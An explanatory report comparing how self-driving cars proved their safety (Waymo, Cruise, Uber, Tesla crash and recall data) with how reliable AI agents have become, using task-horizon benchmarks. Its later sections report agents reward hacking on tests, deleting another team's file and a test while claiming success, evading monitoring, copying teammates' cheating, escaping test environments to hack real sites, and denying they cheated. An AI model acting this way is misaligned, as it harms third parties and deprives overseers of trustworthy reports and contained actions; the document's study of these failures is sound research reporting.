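Self-driving cars reached the public more gradually than the 737 MAX, which carried paying passengers from its first day in service. For years every test car had a safety driver who could take over if the software made a mistake, and a company removed the driver only when it judged the car ready. Driverless miles are the miles a car covers with no human driver aboard.

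Five American programs spent heavily on this problem, with very different results:

| Program | Began | Money | Driverless miles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Google, now Alphabet) | 2009 | About $11 billion raised by the end of 2024, and $16 billion more in 2026 | Over 300 million by October 2026 | Runs driverless taxis in several cities |
| Cruise (General Motors) | 2013 | More than $10 billion | About 5 million by late 2023 | GM stopped funding its taxis in December 2024 |
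| Uber | 2015 | About $2.5 billion, by press estimates | None | Passed the unit to another developer in December 2020 |
| Argo AI (Ford and Volkswagen) | 2016 | About $3.6 billion committed | Few, and never published | Closed in October 2022 |
| Tesla | About 2014 | Not published | Over 1 million by September 2026 | Runs a small driverless service |

The money figures are rough. Waymo's figures show money raised, not money spent, and they leave out the early years, when Google paid for everything. According to a court filing, Google spent $1.1 billion on the project from 2009 to 2015.

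Cruise and Waymo, the most closely matched companies, passed a million driverless miles within about a month of each other in early 2023. By that October, Cruise had driven about five million and Waymo about seven million. Three years later, Waymo had driven more than 300 million, while Cruise no longer had any taxis on the road.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path.

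Uber's engineers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. To avoid false alarms, they had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off during self-driving. Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and on the night of the crash the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone.

Uber's cars had driven roughly three million miles by then. At the average American death rate, the chance of any death in that distance is only about 3 percent, so the crash was a sign that the program was more dangerous than ordinary driving. Testing the cars on a track with a dummy and a bicycle would probably have exposed most of these faults in an afternoon. Uber stopped its road tests for nine months and never put a car on the road without a safety driver. In 2020 it gave the unit to Aurora, another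 developer, and invested $400 million in that company as part of the deal.

### How Cruise lost its permit

The collision that ruined Cruise happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so the taxi started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

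Cruise's staff talked to regulators the next day but didn't tell them plainly about the dragging. Three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had withheld information. The company then stopped all driving, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000.

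Cruise fixed the software quickly, with a recall of 950 cars in November 2023, but it couldn't restore trust as fast. More than a year after the collision, GM gave up on the taxi business, citing the time and money it would still need. Cruise had matched Waymo's progress on a similar budget and with a later start, but it lost the business largely because of how a few people handled the days after one crash.

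### Argo, Tesla and the limits of comparison

Argo closed because its owners lost patience, not because of a similar disaster. Ford decided that profitable self-driving cars were still a long way off and that it would rather spend the money on driver assistance. Argo had started driving without safety drivers only five months earlier, so its closure is weak evidence of how reliable its cars would have become.

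Tesla is a better test of whether exposure is enough. Its customers have driven billions of miles while supervising its software, far more than any rival's test drivers. Yet it started paid rides only in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. In July 2026, it reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). It announced its millionth on September 3, more than three and a half years after Waymo's (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

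Tesla's driverless record is still too short to judge. At the human crash rates Waymo uses, ordinary drivers would have about a 24 percent chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence of safety. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports a much larger total from December 2026, but Tesla didn't make clear whether it included supervised miles. Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026) counts eight crashes in the first two months of service for Tesla's new two-seat taxi. Without the mileage or the severity of the crashes, that count doesn't show whether the taxi is dangerous.

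Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras "aren't enough" and that other sensors are indispensable. If Waymo is right, Tesla's delay may have come from its choice of sensors rather than a shortage of money or miles. The five programs also differed in their managers, cities, starting dates and owners' finances, and five are too few to separate these causes. The comparison does show that several billion dollars didn't guarantee success.

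### Fourteen years to the first million miles

Waymo's safety reports give its driverless mileage at several dates:

| Through | Driverless miles | Average per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1 million | |
| June 2024 | 22 million | 0.3 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 1.6 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 3.3 million |
| March 2026 | About 220 million | 3.8 million |
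| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 3.9 million |

The last row comes from the report Waymo published in September 2026. Alphabet's chief executive has since put the total above 300 million miles, according to the Chinese news item *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026).

Waymo took 14 years to reach its first million miles and three and a half more to reach 271 million. In a March update, Waymo (2026) reported driving over four million miles a week. At that rate, it would take 69 weeks to drive the 275 million death-free miles that RAND's test requires.

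Waymo took 14 years to reach a million driverless miles because for most of that time its cars weren't ready to drive alone. It could easily have afforded RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 test cars, which would cover a million miles in 17 days.

By January 2020, Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with safety drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says Waymo's public driverless service in Phoenix began in 2020. Waymo then took more than two years to reach a million driverless miles. Some of that delay was due to caution, and Waymo could have shortened it by accepting more risk.

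Google spent an average of about $160 million a year on self-driving cars through 2015, whereas GM spent more than $1 billion a year on Cruise. Cruise reached a million driverless miles a little over nine years after its founding, about five years faster than Waymo. That suggests money can save some time, but Cruise also benefited from starting later. Image recognition improved enormously after 2012, thanks mostly to researchers outside the car industry, and Cruise could hire engineers who already understood the problem. The two companies reached a million miles at almost the same time, which fits the idea that both were waiting for the same technology.

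A bigger budget in 2009 would probably have saved Google a few years by paying for more test cars, more sensors and several competing designs. It would have been much less likely to cut 14 years to three or four, because Google would also have had to pay for a general advance in machine learning. Even after that advance, Cruise needed most of a decade with over $10 billion.

### What the forecasts got wrong

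Companies expected to finish much sooner:

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google's Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020 |
| August 2016 | Ford promised cars without steering wheels, in high volume, by 2021 | Argo, its partner, closed in 2022 |
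| November 2017 | GM planned a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo planned up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for about a million rides a day, by 2022 | A June 2026 recall of its main system covered 3,871 vehicles |
| April 2019 | Tesla's Elon Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started paid rides in June 2025 |

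The two closest forecasts, Brin's and GM's, were about three years too early. Waymo is still far from the million rides a day it forecast. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 51,000 a day in California in September 2026, the company's busiest month there. These executives had reasons to sound confident because they were raising money and recruiting engineers, and lists of famous forecasts tend to overrepresent the bad ones.

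By 2016 several companies had cars that could handle ordinary traffic most of the time, and executives seem to have made the same mistake of treating the remaining work as a short final stage. Making the cars handle rare situations took longer than building the first impressive prototypes. Pessimists have been wrong too. Waymo's total mileage grew more than fortyfold in the three years after Cruise collapsed in 2023, so the collapse was not a sign that the whole industry was failing.

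### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures through June 2026 imply these approximate counts:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |
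| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
| Airbag inflated in the driver's own vehicle | 13 | 288 | 95 percent | 92 to 98 percent |

The intervals follow from Waymo's counts, treating the human figures as exact. They allow for luck but not for mistakes in the comparison.

The human figures start from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways, and give more weight to the neighborhoods where the taxis drive most. The benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, over three times the figure for Phoenix.

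The researchers also count vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's figures cover only its own vehicles, so they should be compared with the second rate. Using the first would make Waymo look about twice as bad as it should.

The largest adjustment is for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, and raises the figure for human drivers to match. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries include no such adjustment and are just as favorable.

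Waymo's taxis do best where a careful driver can avoid trouble. They had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 compared with 169. Waymo includes crashes that were entirely someone else's fault, and a taxi waiting at a light can't do much about a driver who hits it from behind.

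### The insurance institute's estimate

Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and for years the rules covered incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, estimated how many of the reported crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. After removing duplicates and cases in which the automation was off, IIHS researchers judged that 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes met that standard.

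Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The 95 percent interval for the 68 percent reduction is about 60 to 76 percent, again treating the human rate as exact. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate.

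The institute's overall result is less favorable than Waymo's mainly because it includes many minor crashes. For injury crashes, the institute found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's 82 percent. This agreement is reassuring, but the two analyses aren't fully independent, because both rely on crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage that it chose to publish. Other companies, including Cruise, don't publish their driverless mileage, so the institute couldn't calculate their crash rates.

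### Objections to the comparison

Some critics object that the average human driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be useful but says nobody knows how many miles they drive. Older cars also raise the human crash rate, but they explain very little of the difference between human drivers and Waymo. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re working with Waymo, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the overall population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

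Empty taxis may also bias the comparison. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car can hit a wall without hurting anyone, while a human-driven car always has at least one person aboard. This probably explains part of the fall in injuries from single-vehicle crashes, of which Waymo had 2 compared with 72 expected. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off fell by just as much.

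Waymo also combines miles from many versions of its software. This is reasonable for measuring how its taxis have affected road safety so far, but less useful for judging next month's version, which may contain new faults. The results exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. They support a narrower claim than "self-driving cars are safer than people," but within those limits the evidence is strong. The benchmark would have to overstate human drivers' rate of injury crashes more than fivefold to account for the whole difference.

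### Why deaths remain unsettled

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful one. At the national rate RAND used, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles. By the end of 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him.

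Neither crash suggests that the taxi drove badly, but a fair count must treat fault the same way for Waymo and for human drivers. With two deaths, RAND's test requires about 578 million miles instead of 275 million. At its recent pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027, and any further death would push the date back. Even then, it would only have shown that its death rate was no worse than the national average.

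Indirect evidence gives some reason for optimism about fatal crashes. The taxis' reduction in crashes compared with human drivers grows with severity, from 82 percent for all injuries to 95 percent for serious ones. It would shrink if the taxis had fewer but worse crashes. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all these crashes, so the results are weak evidence about failures peculiar to machines.

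### Faults that appeared at scale

Waymo's taxis had driven more than 100 million miles before one of their most publicized faults appeared. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said its software had long included a feature to keep the taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, and the taxi drove on.

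Waymo installed the release across most of its fleet in mid-September. The first known incident came on September 22, and police issued 12 citations over the next two months. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's mileage at about two million a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The large fleet exposed the fault within days, where a small group of test cars might have needed weeks. The earlier 100 million miles gave no sign of the fault because it wasn't active then. Relying on an old record after a change is therefore risky, and Waymo changes its software often.

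Engineers found the cause in October and updated every car by November 17. No car hit anyone, but the illegal passes continued after the repair. Austin's school district counted 19, including five after Waymo told it the problem was fixed, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at certain times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused but agreed to a formal recall, which eventually covered 3,067 vehicles.

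At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo taxi that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The taxi then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No," and the taxi drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

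Other faults had been present for years. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles whose software might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. The affected systems went back to March 2022, yet the only incident in the report was in April 2026, after more than 220 million driverless miles. Waymo restricted driving in flood-prone areas that same day, but a permanent repair took longer. According to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), Waymo recalled 3,871 systems two months later because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways, and it limited freeway driving while engineers worked on the software. Almost all of Waymo's experience was on city streets, which had few such zones.

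A company that owns its whole fleet can respond to a fault much faster than Boeing could. Waymo can change every car in days and bar its cars from a road or a type of weather in hours. But proving that a repair worked still takes miles on the road. In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the school bus repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the repair.

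The repair may still have worked. The fault was active for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and its taxis drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months afterward. Most of the incidents could therefore have come later even if the rate per mile had fallen sharply. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The regulator hasn't published the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't yet calculate the rate.

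## How reliable AI agents have become

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, expects AI agents to become reliable as slowly as self-driving cars did. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called improving such systems a "march of nines." A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine, and he said each further nine takes as much work as the one before.

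Karpathy had seen how misleading a good demonstration can be. Around 2014, an early Waymo car drove him around Palo Alto without a mistake, but Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the public until six years later. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months, but he was speaking from memory and said he wasn't sure how many.

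### Equal work, but more and more testing

Reliability growth data at first seem to contradict Karpathy. In the command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, a tenfold gain in reliability took roughly eighty times as much test time. If that pattern continued, a system that reached its first nine after a month of testing would reach its second after almost seven years and its third after more than 500 years.

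That calculation assumes testing at a steady rate. Suppose instead that total exposure grows by a factor of g every year, and that each nine needs k times as much exposure as the last. Then:

years per nine = ln k / ln g

Every nine takes the same amount of time. If k is 80 and exposure grows tenfold a year, each one takes about 1.9 years. If exposure only triples each year, each one takes four years. Both claims can therefore be true, and if the engineering team stays the same size, every nine also takes the same amount of work.

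Exposure would have had to grow about six- to 14-fold a year to match Karpathy's estimate for Tesla. A company that starts with a small fleet can grow that fast for a while. Waymo's total driverless mileage grew about fivefold a year between January 2023 and June 2026, but its weekly mileage has recently almost leveled off. Once exposure grows more slowly, each additional nine of reliability takes longer than the one before.

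Software agents can build up operating experience much faster than cars. Patel suggested that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and that an agent writing code all day would get through seven years' worth of work in far less time. Rare failures would then show up sooner, but so would the harm they cause. Karpathy thought a coding mistake could be at least as serious as a crash, since it might expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

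Patel also objected that much of the work on self-driving cars went into perception and common sense, which large AI models now supply from the start. Karpathy was only partly persuaded, because the models still made many mistakes. Patel's objection is a good reason to expect the first nines to come faster for agents than they did for cars, but a weaker reason to expect the same of the later nines, which depend on rare situations.

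### Why long tasks punish small error rates

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and a single error ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 37 percent (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). With 99.9 percent success per step the chance is 90 percent, and with 99.99 percent it is 99 percent. An agent can also improve its odds by checking its work. If it makes an error on 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, it does as well as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

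The constant-hazard model, which the philosopher Toby Ord applied to AI agents in 2025, extends this reasoning to time. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, so its chance of success on a task of length t is:

2^(−t/h)

Here h is the length of task that the agent completes half the time. This is the same curve as e^(−λt), which describes a machine with a constant failure rate.

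METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, supplies most of the data for checking the model. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. It fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

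For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports METR's horizons as two hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. The constant-hazard model, given the first figure, predicts 44 minutes for the second. The last column below instead uses a curve of the type METR fits, drawn through both of its figures:

| Success rate | Task length, constant-hazard model | Task length, METR-type curve |
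|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80 percent | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90 percent | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99 percent | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 99.9 percent | 12 seconds | 2 seconds |

The bottom rows are untrustworthy because they extend each curve far beyond the data. But they show that a 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to high reliability. An agent that can often complete tasks that take an expert two hours might be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person a minute or two.

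### Do agents fail at random?

If the constant-hazard model were right, an agent that failed a task would have a fair chance of passing on another try. METR normally runs each task six times. Under the constant-hazard model, GPT-5 would get the same result in every run on at most about 7 percent of tasks close to its 50 percent horizon. But METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third. Most of the failures came from particular tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do, so running it again would seldom have helped.

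Very short tasks don't fit the model well either. By its formula, an agent with a one-hour horizon should fail 2 percent of two-minute tasks and 29 percent of 30-minute ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changed with task length between two and 30 minutes.

Tasks do get steadily harder outside that range, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that the 80 percent horizon will remain a fixed fraction of the 50 percent horizon as agents improve. METR reports very similar trends for the two, but any curve that keeps its shape would predict the same thing. A better version of the model gives each task its own failure rate. That explains why GPT-5's results were so consistent and why its 80 percent horizon was shorter than the simple model predicts, since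 the agent can't do some tasks even when they are short.

### The latest task lengths

METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged test set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. In May it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

METR's horizon estimates are already very uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ran from five to 66 hours. When METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended on how it counted cheating. According to Metavert, the 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR ignored those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these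 figures robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

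METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If 1 percent of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 99 percent.

### Whether high reliability improves as fast as the average

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as those at 50 and 80 percent. If they do, agents are also gaining nines at a steady rate. Under the constant-hazard model, a horizon ten times longer cuts the failure rate on a short task to about a tenth. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, which would add a nine about every two years, close to Karpathy's figure for Tesla. Horizons have grown faster since then.

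But nobody has measured the trend above 80 percent reliability, and some evidence suggests that progress is slower at higher reliability. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 49 percent longer than that of OpenAI's earlier o3 model, while its 80 percent horizon was only 25 percent longer. With only one pair of models, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Figures from real work are more troubling. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

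In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these internal data with a forecast that converts a general index of AI capability into METR-style task lengths. The forecast put the 80 percent horizon for September 2026 at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

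Under the constant-hazard model, an agent that completes 46 percent of three-hour tasks should have an 80 percent horizon of about 52 minutes, but the actual figure is 12 minutes. One possible explanation is that real work is messier than a test. Another, which Naam discusses as an objection, is that some of the tasks were impossible. If 15 percent were impossible at any length and the agent followed the constant-hazard model on the rest, its 80 percent horizon would be about 18 minutes. Impossible requests could therefore explain much of the gap. Either way, a user who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five can currently rely on it only for short jobs.

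### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Average accuracy hides differences that matter to users. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both average 50 percent, but a user can learn which jobs to give the first agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes separate scores for these properties. To measure consistency, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) runs each task several times and calculates:

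consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of successful runs on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon imply a score of at least two-thirds.

To score robustness, testers introduce faults, such as a tool that stops working, and divide the agent's accuracy with the faults by its accuracy without them. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent scores 0.75. To score predictability, they compare the agent's stated confidence with how often it is right. To score safety, they calculate the share of tasks on which it broke no rule, such as a ban on destroying data.

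These scores could help a developer find weaknesses cheaply, but they are averages over the situations that testers thought of. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It therefore recommends examining everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result, because an agent might produce correct code but delete someone's files along the way.

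### How often agents cheat

Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and agents sometimes learn to pass the checks without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

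These are some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 percent |
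| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 percent |

The worst model's cheating rate is almost 80 times the best model's, a difference of nearly two nines. Luck can't explain a gap that large, and money alone doesn't explain it either, since Google is one of the richest developers. The test is good evidence that some developers have learned to prevent common kinds of cheating much better than others.

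The 0.8 percent result is much weaker evidence about rare cheating. A model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would also score 0.8 percent. More runs of the same scenarios would make the figure more precise but wouldn't show what the model does in scenarios outside those 25.

The score also depends on catching agents that cheat. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at this, and plants loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect automatically when an agent uses one. The count is trustworthy for the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others. Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't solve the problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by Britain's AI Security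 Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it.

Agents that behave well alone may behave badly in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted, 94 percent cheated too, including agents from models that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents who saw it still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

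As with separately written programs, an engineer therefore can't assume that agents fail independently. If agents can see each other's work, one agent's cheating may be enough to make the others cheat too.

### Failures in real use

Records from real use cover situations that test designers may not have imagined. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 percent each. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then said it had converted the tests. Because Zhang counted all the sessions, these are true rates, and 8,600 sessions are enough to measure a 2 percent rate quite precisely. But they came from a public collection and from the traffic of Zhang's own organization, so they may not represent how most people use agents. They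 are also too few to learn much about a failure that happens once in a million sessions.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An AI classifier rated 121 of them, or 3.4 percent, as severe, meaning that the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small annoyance. The 3.4 percent is a share of reported incidents, and the rate of severe harm per task can't be calculated from it without knowing how often people used agents.

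OpenAI has also published cases of its own agents misbehaving. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of its agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes in August, on the same day that the British institute made a disclosure. One agent in these reports faked identities to plant malware, and another broke into a real website.

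One such case proves that a failure can happen, and engineers can study it to find the cause, as Apollo's engineers did with the fuel cell. But a list of cases can't show how often agents fail, because it leaves out uneventful runs and any incidents that OpenAI missed or chose not to publish. If the list grows, agents may be getting worse, people may be using them more, or OpenAI may be looking harder. A company with no published cases may simply have weaker monitoring.

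Frequent, minor misbehavior might give some warning of rare, serious failures. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If that relationship were stable, developers could estimate the risk of serious failures from cheating rates, much as car companies use minor crashes to estimate the risk of deadly ones. Nobody has yet measured the relationship well enough to convert one rate into the other.

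### What the spending explains

Agents have become more capable while developers have spent rapidly increasing sums on them. *METR Time Horizons* cites research by Whitfill and colleagues that found that the computing power used for AI and METR's task lengths both grew three- to fourfold a year. Spending probably explains much of the improvement in agents, because developers need computing power to train larger models and run experiments, though the parallel growth alone doesn't prove it.

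In 2024 and 2025, task lengths grew faster without a matching acceleration in computing power, which suggests that researchers had found better methods. Money still helped, because it paid for the researchers and their experiments. AI now does part of that work too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI doing research.

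Evidence about rare, serious failures has not grown as quickly. METR's test of one model involves about 1,000 runs. Computers could finish these in a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check runs that look like cheating. More staff could shorten that. But showing that an agent fails severely in no more than one task in a million would take about three million realistic tasks without a severe failure, and a reliable way to check each task for one.

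Developers also replace their models quickly, and an old model's record may not apply to the new one. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are dated six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon.

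## Safety schedules when AI developers compete

Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, while AI companies replace their best models every few months, largely because a company that falls behind its competitors can lose customers and investors. To make each model safe, a developer must rely on what it learned from the last one and the work it can finish before a rival catches up.

### When developers can learn from use

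Airliners became safer through service because four conditions usually held:

- Someone noticed each failure.
- Society could survive it.
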